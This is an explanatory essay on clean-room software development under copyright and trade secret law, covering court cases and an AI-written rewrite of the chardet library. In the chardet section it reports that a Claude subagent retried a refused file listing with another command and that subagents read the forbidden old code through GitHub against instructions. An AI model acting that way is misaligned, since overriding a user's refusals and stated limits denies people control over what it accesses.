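Altai, a Texas software company, used a clean-room process to replace code that an employee had copied. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described the events in its 1992 opinion. In 1984, Altai hired Claude Arney from its competitor Computer Associates. Arney secretly brought the source code of ADAPTER, a component that let Computer Associates' job-scheduling program run on different IBM operating systems. He used it to write a similar component for Altai called OSCAR. About 30 percent of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER.

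Altai's president, James Williams, learned about the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. He had Arney identify the copied parts and then excluded him from the rewrite. Altai locked away the ADAPTER code and gave the job to eight programmers who had not worked on the original OSCAR and were not allowed to look at it. Williams gave them a description of the operating system services the program needed, and they took about six months to write the replacement.

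Altai had to pay $364,444 for the original version, but the courts found that the new one did not infringe copyright. Before comparing the programs, they set aside what copyright does not protect, including general ideas and features the program needed to work with IBM's systems, and they found little similarity in what remained. Separating the programmers from the copied code had worked, even though Altai started with a program that it knew contained copied code.

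The appeals court treated trade secrets differently. Altai knew during the rewrite that Arney had broken his duty of confidentiality, so Computer Associates could still argue that even the new version used its trade secrets. That claim eventually failed because Computer Associates had brought it too late under Texas law. The courts therefore never decided whether the eight programmers had received a trade secret through Altai's description.

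### Why a trade secret needs a stricter clean room

The two claims in *Altai* had different outcomes because copyright and trade secret law protect different things. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, such as the particular code in a program, but not the idea itself, or a method or system. An exposed engineer can therefore read copyrighted code, work out what it does, and write a specification to pass those ideas to the clean side.

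A trade secret can be an idea, such as a formula, a method, a test result or a business plan, and rewording it doesn't make it any less secret. If an exposed engineer describes a confidential method in the specification, the specification is contaminated. The product will then use the secret even if the clean side is honest and writes every line of code from scratch.

The table gives invented examples from a specification for a program that schedules jobs on a computer. In them, the exposed team has lawful access to a competitor's confidential code and test results, but no right to use them in its own product.

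| What the specification contains | Where the exposed team learned it | If only copyright matters | If trade secrets matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept job files in the standard format | A public manual | Pass | Pass |
| Retry a failed job three times | The competitor's code | Pass | Return, unless there is an independent source |
| Run the longest jobs first, which halves waiting time | The competitor's test results | Pass | Return, unless there is an independent source |
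| Twelve lines of code for sorting jobs | The competitor's code | Return | Return |

The Sedona Conference asks that the specification not include, refer to, derive from or otherwise use protected information, so removing the secret details is not enough. A monitor who knows the secret can check whether the specification states it. Checking whether the specification is derived from the secret is much harder, because a requirement based on a secret can look like any other.

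The commentary suggests that the exposed team link each requirement to public information or to know-how the company had already documented. In the table, "retry a failed job three times" could pass if a published textbook recommended it, or if the company's own design notes had done so before it received the competitor's code. The date of the notes matters because any written after the company received the code might have drawn on it.

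This test is useful, but it doesn't fully prove that a requirement was not derived from the secret, because a source shows only that the company could have found the idea elsewhere. Suppose public textbooks recommend ten ways to order jobs, and the competitor's secret test results show which one works best. An engineer who had seen those results could choose that method because of them and still accurately cite a textbook for it in the specification.

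The rewrites in *Launder-Bench* were also derived from the original programs, through descriptions of those programs. A copyright clean room allows that kind of derivation as long as the new program doesn't copy protected expression, but a trade secret clean room has to prevent it, at least for anything the competitor is entitled to keep secret.

The safest solution is for someone who has never seen the secret to write the specification from public sources. That isn't always possible. Phoenix needed to know exactly how IBM's BIOS behaved, so someone had to study it. But a company that only wants to build a good scheduling program doesn't need to know how its competitor's program works.

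### A clean room for client B

The advisory firm is in a similar position. Its agent has read client A's plan for a price rise in March, and the firm now has to advise client B. B is not entitled to know anything in A's plan, so the exposed side has no reason to write a specification. The firm can start the clean side with B's question, B's own documents and public filings.

The firm could still leak A's plan by letting someone who has seen it write the instructions. Suppose the partner who advised A writes this brief for the team working for B: "Review B's prices. Consider what happens if a major rival charges more from spring. Use public sources only." The team learns from this what to investigate and when the change might come, which is the most valuable part of A's plan. But the brief does not name A or repeat a sentence from the plan, and a monitor concerned only with copyright would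 approve it.

Under the commentary's stricter test, the monitor would ask where the partner got the idea of a price rise in spring. If the partner had no source except A's plan, the monitor would return the brief. If the partner found an analyst's report that predicted the rise, the brief would have a public source, but A's plan might still be why the partner picked that report out of dozens. It would be better for a partner who has never worked for A to speak to B and then write the brief.

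The protocol also needs careful wording. Telling client B's team not to use "client A's planned price rise" would disclose the plan to people who must not know about it. Even "client A's pricing plans" would suggest that A was considering a change. The firm could instead tell the team not to use any non-public information about B's competitors, and give the monitor a separate list with the details. This wording also avoids revealing that A is a client.

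The monitor should also be careful about rejecting the finished memo, because it goes back to B's team, on the clean side. If the monitor keeps returning the memo whenever it discusses prices in March, the team may guess why. A rejected specification doesn't carry this risk because it goes back to the exposed team. The firm can reduce the risk by putting most of its effort into checking what B's team receives. If the monitor still finds a problem in the memo, the firm should look for the message or document that caused it instead of asking the team to reword the advice.

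Finally, the partner who approves the memo should also be someone who has never worked for A. The partner who advised A knows what A is about to do, and might therefore reject a draft that recommends holding prices and ask for another. If the next draft recommends a price rise, A's plan will have influenced the advice even though nobody who wrote it had seen the plan.

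## How courts decide whether a trade secret was used

The owner of a trade secret may still sue a company that runs a clean room. In an American civil case, a judge or jury then has to decide whether the company more likely than not used the secret. Trade secret law doesn't cover all confidential information, but it has given courts decades of practice in inferring influence from incomplete evidence.

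### What the law forbids

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), codified in *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (govinfo). It defines a trade secret as business, financial, scientific or technical information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Client A's plan to raise prices by 8 percent in March would probably qualify until A announces it.

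Under the DTSA, a person can misappropriate a secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. Acquisition counts if the person knows, or has reason to know, that the secret was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. Disclosure or use without consent can count even if the person obtained the secret honestly, provided they knew or should have known that they had a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. The advisory firm, for example, was entitled to read A's plan but would misappropriate it by using it for client B. The Act also covers secrets learned by accident or mistake, which could include those an agent reads when it opens a file in the wrong folder.

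Client B, by contrast, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the firm was breaking a duty to A. A memo that cites only public filings would give B little reason to suspect a breach.

Under the Act, improper means do not include reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) or "independent derivation" (reaching the same information without the owner's secret). If B's own analysts work out from the cost of raw materials that A will raise its prices by 8 percent, A has no claim against them.

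The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive makes similar exceptions. It also covers "infringing goods", whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. The goods don't have to contain the secret or look like the owner's product, but the benefit has to be significant. That would rule out an influence as faint as the traces of a PIN that Bhardwaj and colleagues found in lists of random numbers. If B used A's plan to set its prices, A could argue that the marketing of B's goods had benefited significantly from the plan.

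### Use without resemblance

The DTSA does not define "use". In 2021, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted the word broadly in a case about microspheres, tiny particles that release a drug slowly after an injection. Oakwood Laboratories had spent about twenty years and more than $130 million on them. The drug company Aurobindo discussed a collaboration with Oakwood, received some of its secrets under a confidentiality agreement, and then withdrew. Months later it hired Dr. Thanoo, the scientist who had designed Oakwood's process. Within a year it told investors it was developing four microsphere products. According to Oakwood, Aurobindo had no previous experience in the field and its group had invested only $6 million in the four products.

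The trial judge dismissed Oakwood's complaint four times. He wanted Oakwood to show that Aurobindo had replicated its technology and that Oakwood's secrets were the only possible source. The Third Circuit rejected both requirements. Justia's *Oakwood Laboratories LLC v. Thanoo* (2021) summarises the ruling as saying that use covers every way of taking commercial advantage of a secret. The court adopted an older definition that includes relying on a secret to "assist or accelerate" research or development. It also reasoned that "use" had to mean more than replication because Congress had listed "replicates" separately in the criminal part of the statute.

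The court also held that Oakwood had suffered harm even though Aurobindo had not launched a product, because Aurobindo had avoided research costs that Oakwood had paid. At that stage the court had to assume that Oakwood's factual allegations were true. It decided only that they made it plausible that Aurobindo had used the secrets, not that it had done so.

A secret can also be useful because it shows what not to do. Moran (2004), in *Computer Associates International v. Quest Software, Inc*, quotes an earlier Illinois decision, which found that a competitor's drawings had helped engineers even if they copied nothing, because the drawings showed them "what pitfalls to avoid". An agent that drops an option from its advice to B because of A's plan would be doing something similar.

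Legal use and derivation overlap, but either can occur without the other. If the agent avoids the number 8 in an unrelated list because it has read A's plan, the list derives from the plan, but a court would be unlikely to call this use because nobody gains anything from it. Conversely, in *O2 Micro v. Monolithic Power Systems* (2005), a federal court in California held that internal experiments with a secret can be use. A company could run such experiments, abandon them, and sell the same product it would have sold anyway. By the same reasoning, the advisory firm might use A's plan by checking its advice to B against the plan, even if it left the advice unchanged.

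### Inferring use from the circumstances

Direct proof of use is rare, so courts let owners rely on circumstantial evidence. In *Stratienko v. Cordis* (2005), the Sixth Circuit held that a jury may infer use if the defendant had access to the secret and made something similar. Access alone is weaker evidence. The Third Circuit noted in *Oakwood* that a company may hire a competitor's former employee for lawful or unlawful reasons, and that the hiring doesn't show which.

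*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, collects cases in which the owner of a trade secret could point to signs that another company had used it, even without access to that company's internal information.

| Case | Evidence of use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *WeRide v. Huang* (2019) | A rival showed advanced self-driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and mounted its radar where WeRide did | Preliminary injunction |
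| *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015) | The two programs had the same oddities and bugs | Case allowed to continue |
| *Yeiser v. Teknor Apex* (2017) | A company that had never been able to build a compact hose released one after receiving confidential designs | Case allowed to continue |

A court that lets a case continue has found only that use is plausible. To get a preliminary injunction, the owner usually has to show that it will probably win. In *WeRide*, an expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in ten weeks. The radar's position also mattered, because most competitors put theirs elsewhere and WeRide's source code would have been useful only with the radar in that spot.

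Shared errors, like those Intel pointed to in NEC's microcode, can be particularly strong evidence. Concealment can also count against a defendant. Moran treated attempts by Quest's employees to erase files as possible evidence of misappropriation.

Beck Reed Riden argue that AI makes these signs harder to read. Companies often release models with new abilities, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft, and even the developers cannot fully explain how a model works. They are concerned with stolen code or methods used to build a model. If an agent instead read a document before writing a memo, a good log could show whether the document was in its context, but not whether it influenced the memo.

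Agents may also change how courts interpret timing and missing records. If an agent can write in a few days a program that once took a team a year, fast development is weaker evidence of copying. Missing records may look more suspicious, because recording an agent's inputs automatically takes much less effort than keeping engineering notebooks.

### Who has to prove what

The owner first has to prove that the information is a trade secret. *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* (Vinti and Choy, 2026) explains that a trade secret, unlike a patent, is not presumed valid. It argues that the reasonable measures an owner must take to keep information secret now include controlling what AI agents may retrieve, combine, store and send. If A had let its agents post the price plan where outsiders could read it, the advisory firm could argue that A had lost its trade secret protection.

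The owner also has to describe the secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the industry. This is difficult before the owner has seen the defendant's records, because a narrow description may miss what the defendant took and a broad one will include public information.

Defendants don't always have to prove independent development, even though lawyers often call it a defence. In *Sargent Fletcher v. Able* (2003), a California appeals court held that the burden of proving improper use stays with the trade secret's owner throughout. In *Moore v. Kulicke & Soffa* (2003), the Third Circuit similarly held under Pennsylvania law that the defendant has to produce some evidence of independent development, and the owner then has to persuade the jury that the defendant used the secret. A defendant who had access to the secret, made something similar, and has no records of its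 own work is still likely to have difficulty defending the case.

The more-likely-than-not standard is hard to apply to a single output from an agent. Suppose A can prove from logs that the firm's agent had A's plan in its context when it advised B to raise prices. The agent gives that advice in 50 runs out of 100 without the plan and in 80 out of 100 with it. If the plan only ever pushes the agent towards a rise, it accounts for 30 of those 80 recommendations. The chance that the plan changed this recommendation is then 37.5 percent, which is too low for A to prove that it did.

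However, the plan could also turn some recommendations to raise prices into advice against a rise. At the extreme, it would do this to 20 of the original 50 recommendations and turn all 50 of the other answers into recommendations to raise prices. The total would still be 80, but the plan would account for 50 of them, or 62.5 percent. The test results are therefore consistent with A either winning or losing on this point. A's lawyers would do better to argue that the firm relied on the plan to help prepare its advice, since use doesn't require the plan to have changed the result.

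### Clean rooms that failed in court

A clean room gives a defendant evidence of independent development, but courts look at what information went into it. uPI Semiconductor, a Taiwanese company founded by former employees of its competitor Richtek, makes chips that convert one voltage to another. Richtek accused it of stealing circuit design files. In 2010, uPI ended a case before the US International Trade Commission by agreeing to an order that barred it from importing chips that contained Richtek's trade secrets or were made using them.

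uPI then hired outside firms to design new chips and said it had given them neither Richtek's secrets nor its own old designs. The Commission accepted that uPI had developed the new chips independently, whatever their similarities to Richtek's. Newman (2014), in *uPI Semiconductor Corporation v. International Trade Commission*, reversed that finding for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Commission's decisions.

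A uPI employee, Charles Chang, supplied the configuration file and library of circuit symbols that the outside designers needed. The configuration file contained 23 lines identical to lines in Richtek's. Chang told one of uPI's experts by telephone that he had found the file in an old graduate school notebook, and told another that he had created it himself. He never testified, because uPI had disclosed his role too late for Richtek to question him. The new circuit diagrams also repeated stray markings and apparent design errors from Richtek's files. uPI's expert said the errors were common knowledge but had no documents to support this.

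Newman wrote that the possibility of independent development is not evidence that it happened. The case also shows how a secret can get into a clean room through a supporting file that nobody considers part of the design. For an agent, such a file might be a prompt template, a tool description or a saved memory. Whoever supplies these files needs to be able to explain where they came from.

Computer Associates brought the *Quest* case after buying Platinum in 1999. Quest hired five people who had worked on Platinum's database software and gave them similar jobs on a competing program. It told them not to bring confidential material, but some brought copies of Platinum's source code and consulted it as they worked. Computer Associates' expert estimated that the first version of Quest's program contained 2,626 of the 2,791 lines in one part of the original. The two programs also shared fifteen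 identical lines of comments, which are notes to programmers that don't affect how a program runs.

After learning of the similarities, Quest had a clean team rewrite the parser, the component that interprets database commands. The team finished in January 2004, but Moran still granted a preliminary injunction. The rewrite did not cover other disputed parts of the program, and Quest had not yet released the new version. The rewrite had also taken about a year, which supported Computer Associates' argument that the parser was hard to write without its code. The Sedona Conference likewise notes that a clean room can be used to refute a claim of independent development.

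Quest's trial lawyer had seen the original code because of the lawsuit and had communicated with the clean team. Moran had no reason to think the lawyer had passed on anything improper. But because Quest was relying on the clean room as a defence, Computer Associates was entitled to check what had entered it, so Quest had to hand over the lawyer's messages to the team, though not the team's messages to him. A firm that uses an agent on the clean side should expect the other party to ask for the agent's instructions too, including any that a lawyer wrote.

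Separating teams also doesn't help if the exposed team had no right to study the material. In March 2025, the High Court in London ruled largely for IBM against LzLabs, a Swiss company that makes software for running IBM mainframe programs on other computers. LzLabs' British subsidiary, Winsopia, had licensed IBM's mainframe software and broken the licence by using that software to help develop LzLabs' competing product. Keeping LzLabs' programmers away from IBM's software would not have cured the breach, because Winsopia, the exposed team, had committed it.

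### xAI v. OpenAI: receiving a secret is not enough

In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over eight employees who had left xAI, allegedly for OpenAI. xAI said two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken confidential material, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI".

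xAI's new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. His slides allegedly contained details of how xAI trained its Grok 4 model, and the first page carried the words "confidential material". Lin dismissed the case again on June 15, 2026, this time without permission to amend. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she held that asking a candidate about previous work is a normal part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft.

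xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers should have recognised a trade secret. Li might not have displayed the slides, and the engineers could have thought "confidential" referred to his recruitment. Lin added that even if the engineers had known about the trade secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had passively received them. In her reading of the DTSA, acquisition requires active conduct, and possession alone is not misappropriation.

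The ruling would help client B more than the advisory firm. B might unknowingly receive a memo influenced by A's plan, whereas the firm knows that the plan is confidential and chose to run an agent that can read it. It is harder to decide whether the firm used the plan if none of its employees intended the agent to rely on it. The DTSA refers to what a person knew, so a court would probably look at what the firm and its staff knew about the agent's access. Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, written after AI agents compromised parts of the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes the courts' guidance on liability as uncertain.

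### The argument over inevitable disclosure

Some American courts will act before anyone has used a secret, if an employee's new job would inevitably lead them to rely on it. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew its plans for sports drinks, accepted a job at Quaker, which owned Gatorade. The appeals court in Chicago upheld an order barring him from the new job for several months. The court didn't require proof that he had taken documents or planned to betray PepsiCo's secrets.

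Supporters of the doctrine argue that people can't forget what they know when they make decisions. Redmond could honestly try to ignore PepsiCo's plans and still set Gatorade's prices differently because of them. PepsiCo would have struggled to prove this afterwards, so an injunction in advance might have been its only useful protection.

Opponents of the inevitable disclosure doctrine argue that it punishes people for what they know rather than what they have done. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it can act as a non-compete agreement that the employee never signed. The doctrine would also discourage people from changing jobs and taking their general skills with them. OpenAI's lawyers argued that xAI's original complaint depended on this doctrine, which California does not recognise (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2025). Jenner & Block note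 that other states' approaches vary.

The DTSA is closer to the opponents' position. A court may not stop someone from taking a job, and it may place conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

The main objections are much weaker for an agent. An agent has no career that an order could damage, and a deployer can easily start a new run without the secret, which is impossible with a human employee. The supporters' argument about memory also applies more directly, since a model computes every token from everything in its context. But the secret may still not change a particular recommendation, and a court that follows the California rule would still require evidence that someone had acquired, disclosed or used the secret. The argument is therefore better as a reason for the advisory firm to give B's work to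 a fresh agent than as proof that an exposed agent misused A's plan.

### What a court can order

A court can forbid a defendant from using a secret and order the defendant to take steps to protect it. It can also award the owner's losses and any additional profit the defendant made from the secret, or set a reasonable royalty instead. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the DTSA lets the court award exemplary damages of up to twice the other damages. Vinti and Choy cite *Propel Fuels v. Phillips 66* (2025), in which a California court awarded $604.9 million, including $195 million in exemplary damages. Phillips 66 had received Propel's secrets while considering whether to buy the company.

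A *head-start injunction* keeps the defendant out of the market for roughly as long as it saved by using the secret. If independent development would have taken 24 months and the secret reduced that to 10, the court might bar sales for 14 months. The court must therefore estimate how long independent development would have taken, which the two sides will usually dispute. In *Quest*, Moran thought it almost impossible to put a monetary value on the defendant's head start, which was one reason for granting an injunction instead of leaving Computer Associates to claim damages later.

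Courts and settlements can also require a company to rewrite its product in a clean room or accept outside monitoring. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017. It accused a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to found a company that Uber later bought. Judge William Alsup found strong evidence that Levandowski had taken the files but much less evidence that Uber's designs contained Waymo's secrets, so he focused on containing the exposure. He ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue, and to identify everyone who had seen or heard any part of the files. Uber also had to log Levandowski's communications about lidar and let Waymo's lawyers and an expert inspect its work.

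Waymo and Uber settled during the trial in February 2018. Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million, and Uber promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its technology. In 2019, more than a year after the settlement, Uber disclosed that an independent software expert with access to its code had made adverse findings about certain functions in its self-driving software, and that it might have to redesign them or pay for a licence.

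These remedies suit products better than advice. Once B has read the memo and raised its prices, rewriting the memo won't undo the effect. A court could bar the firm from advising B about prices until A's plan becomes public. But if A finds out only after March, an injunction would achieve little and A would have to seek damages.

### When the government must prove an independent source

American criminal law has a stricter rule for evidence that may derive from compelled testimony. The Fifth Amendment allows people to refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. The government can compel them to testify by granting immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that if the government later prosecutes the witness, it must prove that its evidence came from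 a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

*United States v. North* shows how demanding this can be. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in July 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, and television networks broadcast his testimony. To prepare, prosecutors sealed the evidence they had already collected, and they avoided the broadcasts and news reports. In 1989 a jury convicted North on three counts.

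The federal appeals court in Washington set aside North's convictions in 1990. The prosecutors had largely avoided exposure to his immunized testimony, but many of their witnesses had watched or read it, and the trial judge had not properly checked whether it had affected what they said. The appeals court required the judge to examine each witness's evidence, line by line if necessary. It also held that the government could not use the immunized testimony even to refresh witnesses' memories of events they had seen. In 1991 Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and an important witness, said that North's testimony had influenced his own. The prosecutor then dropped the case.

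*Kastigar* differs from trade secret law mainly in who has to prove the source. The government has to show that its own evidence came from an independent source, though usually only to the civil standard of more likely than not. It is also in the best position to trace that evidence. In a trade secret case, the burden usually falls on the owner, who may have seen only the finished product.

The advisory firm could hold itself to the *Kastigar* standard even though trade secret law doesn't require it. Before anyone working for B had contact with A's plan, the firm would save a dated copy of B's question, documents and instructions. It would then trace each part of the memo to that material or to a source found later by someone who had not been exposed to the plan. Under *North*, it would also have to check whether the people who supplied the facts had been exposed. If an industry expert had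 discussed A's plan with the partner who advised A, the firm could not treat an interview with that expert as a clean source, even if the agent writing the memo had never seen the plan.

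## Clean rooms staffed by AI agents

An AI agent can do the clean team's work. The deployer can start it with an empty context, give it only approved documents and log every file it opens. No company has that much control over a human engineer, who brings years of memories to the job. George Harrison lost a copyright case over "My Sweet Lord" because a judge decided he had subconsciously reused an older song. The law firm Holland & Knight's 2022 article *Using AI to Develop a Better Clean Room* uses the case to explain the appeal of software. With software, a company accused of taking an idea could show a court exactly which inputs and instructions produced its version.

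Today's agents only partly meet this standard. A model may have learned the protected material in training. An agent may search for files that nobody gave it, and its instructions may come from someone who has seen the protected material. All three happened in early 2026, when a programmer used an agent to rewrite a popular software library and then published the transcripts.

### The chardet rewrite

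The chardet library detects a text file's character encoding so that Python programs can read the text correctly. It gets more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by adapting code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard saying in 2021 that he had no real way to change the licence.

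In early March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite, under the MIT licence, which imposes very few conditions. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code in five days. Blanchard estimates that it would have taken him months alone, and reports that the new version is more accurate and 41 times faster.

He describes the process as an approximation of a clean room. He wrote the requirements, which included keeping the same public functions and using no LGPL code, and Claude built the program in an empty repository (a project folder with a recorded history). He told Claude not to look at the existing chardet code. Claude could run commands from the version-control program Git without his approval, but needed it for other commands. Because Git can download any public repository, Claude could still have reached the old code.

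### What Claude read

On the first day, 25 February, a Claude subagent tried to list every file in the old chardet folder on Blanchard's computer. Blanchard refused permission and interrupted Claude, but the subagent tried again with a different command, which he also refused. Claude stopped searching this way after Blanchard moved the new project to a folder that did not share a parent with the old one.

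Old source code still entered Claude's context in five sessions.

| Date | Old files | Why Claude read them | What Claude took from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February (two sessions) | `charsets.py` | Blanchard asked it to | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard asked it to | Which languages use which encodings, and character substitutions |
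| 26 February | `__init__.py`, two versions | Blanchard wanted to test the new program against old versions | Names and types of parameters |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py`, `__init__.py` | Subagents chose to | A confidence threshold, a table of encoding names, and default settings |

The last session worried Blanchard most. He had asked Claude to support four settings from version 6.0.0. To find out how those settings behaved, one subagent read the public documentation, and another used a tool connected to GitHub, which hosts the old code, to read all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`. That file shows how the old program ran its detectors and chose between their results.

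Claude had finished and saved the new detection engine two days earlier, so the file cannot have influenced that version, though it could have influenced anything Claude wrote afterwards. Moving the project folder had hidden only the copy on Blanchard's disk, and the same code was still available over the network.

Blanchard writes in his summary that subagents read old code in three sessions despite his instructions. This doesn't quite match his log, because he had requested the files himself in three of the five sessions. According to the log, Claude never opened the files that handled most of the old program's detection, including its frequency tables.

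### What the model remembered

A log of opened files doesn't show what a model learned in training. To test what Claude had learned about chardet, Blanchard asked it to describe the program from memory, without searching the web or running commands. Claude explained how the old program checked whether a byte sequence was valid in each encoding and used letter frequencies to choose between the encodings that remained.

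Claude also made mistakes. It left out several detectors, misdescribed how others were related, and gave an incorrect formula for confidence in one common encoding. It invented the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for steps that have only numbers in the real code. Claude seemed to know chardet as an experienced programmer might, with a good grasp of the design but a patchy memory for details. A human programmer with that knowledge would probably fail The Sedona Conference's suggested questionnaire for a clean team.

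Blanchard argues that training is a smaller risk than context, because a model can copy text exactly from its context but can't reliably reconstruct it from training. This argument is reasonable for copied code but much less reassuring for ideas, because Claude remembered the overall design best, and the design would be more useful to a competitor than the exact wording of the code.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, since research that Blanchard himself cites suggests that such instructions reduce the reproduction of training data without eliminating it. The influence of training is also harder to test than the influence of context. The advisory firm can rerun its agent without client A's plan, but to find out what Claude would have written without knowing chardet, someone would have to train another Claude on everything except chardet.

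The same question came up in October 2026 over ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate Adobe's creative software. According to Guadamuz's *Recreating Adobe* (2026), the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate seven Adobe applications, which the project calls clean-room versions built from public specifications. Guadamuz points out that nobody yet knows whether that description would survive scrutiny. When he asked Claude about its abilities, it replied that it couldn't always tell whether its code resembled code from its training.

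### How similar the two versions are

Blanchard compared the old and new code with JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' programs. JPlag ignores formatting and variable names, so it can recognise copied code even if someone has renamed the variables. Versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 were 0.04 percent similar on average and 1.30 percent at most. The three matches, 47 small units of code in all, were a list of imports, the set-up for a command-line tool, and a false match between two unrelated lists.

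Average similarity can hide copied code. Version 6.0.0 kept its detection code from version 5.2.0, but their average similarity was only 3.30 percent because Blanchard had also added a great deal of new code. The maximum similarity of 80.05 percent made the connection obvious. For version 7.0.0, the maximum of 1.30 percent is therefore better evidence than the average that Claude did not copy large parts of the old program.

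A second tool, Copydetect, compares programs file by file. It found two substantive overlaps between `universaldetector.py` and the new program: a way of counting empty bytes and a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard says anyone might arrive at these from the Unicode standard. He may be right, but the subagents had read `universaldetector.py` in full. The project's history could show whether Claude wrote those parts before or after 27 February.

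The designs are also very different. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel and picked the result with the highest confidence score, whereas the new one applies twelve steps in sequence. Blanchard adds that independently written detectors from Google and Mozilla use the same general techniques as his new version, which suggests the problem leads developers to those techniques.

None of this proves that the new version is independent of the old one. Corbet gives the example of a model translating chardet into Lisp, another programming language. The similarity would be low, but most people would still say the translation derived from the original. The rewrites in *Launder-Bench* were also hard to match to their sources.

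### The dispute over the licence

Pilgrim, who had left public internet life in 2011, objected within two days of the release. He argued that the maintainers could not change the licence, and that their claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". In his view, using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

Blanchard agreed that the separation required for a traditional clean room had not existed. But he called a clean room "a means to an end, not the end itself". The end is a program that isn't legally a derivative of the old one, and he believed his measurements showed directly that his program wasn't. In his first reply, he wrote that he had started with no access to the old source tree. The transcripts he published later were more complete than that account, which is a good reason to trust logs over recollections.

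The strongest support for Blanchard came from Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, quotes his observation that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions in the new one. Fontana added that he wasn't persuaded the new version was a copy or derivative work, in a discussion that Beasley (2026) started on a mailing list for the Fedora operating system. But he questioned putting an MIT licence on code written almost entirely by AI, which may not be copyrightable. Blanchard then switched to 0BSD, a licence with even fewer conditions.

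Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite but found the arguments on both sides credible. It troubled him that Blanchard had worked on the old code for a decade, that Claude had probably trained on it, and that the rewrite kept the old name. The Build's *You never actually own a project, you merely look after it* sides entirely with Pilgrim.

Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright and calls this one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts. She suggests that AI can help as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person who implements it. That argument doesn't work very well here, because Claude had seen the old code too.

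*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes the chardet dispute, which had not reached a court when the paper was written, as a clear example of using AI to strip a licence from code. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software licences, is leading an analysis that he expects to take a long time. In the meantime, he advises commercial users of chardet to call their lawyers.

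### If the old code had been secret

The arguments in Blanchard's favour depend on copyright. Anyone may read chardet, learn how it works and use its ideas. If chardet had instead been a confidential program running only on its owner's servers, and Blanchard had no right to use its secrets in a new product, the items in the last column of the table could be evidence of misappropriation.

The confidence threshold, for example, was 0.20 in version 6.0.0, and Claude read it from `universaldetector.py` so that the new version could behave the same way. Copyright is unlikely to protect a single number, and copying one would barely affect JPlag's similarity score. But if the owner had found the best threshold through years of confidential testing, copying it could save a competitor all of that work.

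Blanchard's requirements could also have carried a secret into the new program. In one, he told Claude to avoid large tables written directly into the code, because a recent version of Python took too long to load them. Version 6.0.0 of the old program contained more than 280,000 lines of generated code, so he probably learned this from it. A competitor who learned the same lesson from confidential code could avoid the mistake without copying any text that would reveal the source.

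The law firm Holland & Knight recommends that nobody who has seen the protected idea build the AI clean room. It also warns that a company might have asked its software to design a better mousetrap only because an inventor had already sent it one, which logs of the agent's work can't settle. The firm suggests setting a broader task, such as trapping any animal, and keeping a record of every design the software produces. This makes it easier to argue that the company wasn't aiming for the inventor's design, but it also produces many useless designs.

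Ownership is also a weaker defence for a secret. Blanchard points out that he wrote 510 of the 567 lines in `universaldetector.py`, and every line of some other files that Claude read, so he could license his own work as he liked. An engineer who develops a secret for an employer usually can't take it to another project, even after writing every word of it.

Gregg and Koustenis (2026), in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, warn that putting confidential code into an AI tool may itself break a contract or misappropriate a trade secret, whatever the tool produces. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming agent. Within hours, a developer had given the code to a competing AI system, which rewrote it in Python. The developer called the result a clean-room rewrite, although the system had the original code as input.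 Gregg and Koustenis report that Anthropic's copyright notices removed direct copies but not the rewrite.

### The RecreationWorld audit

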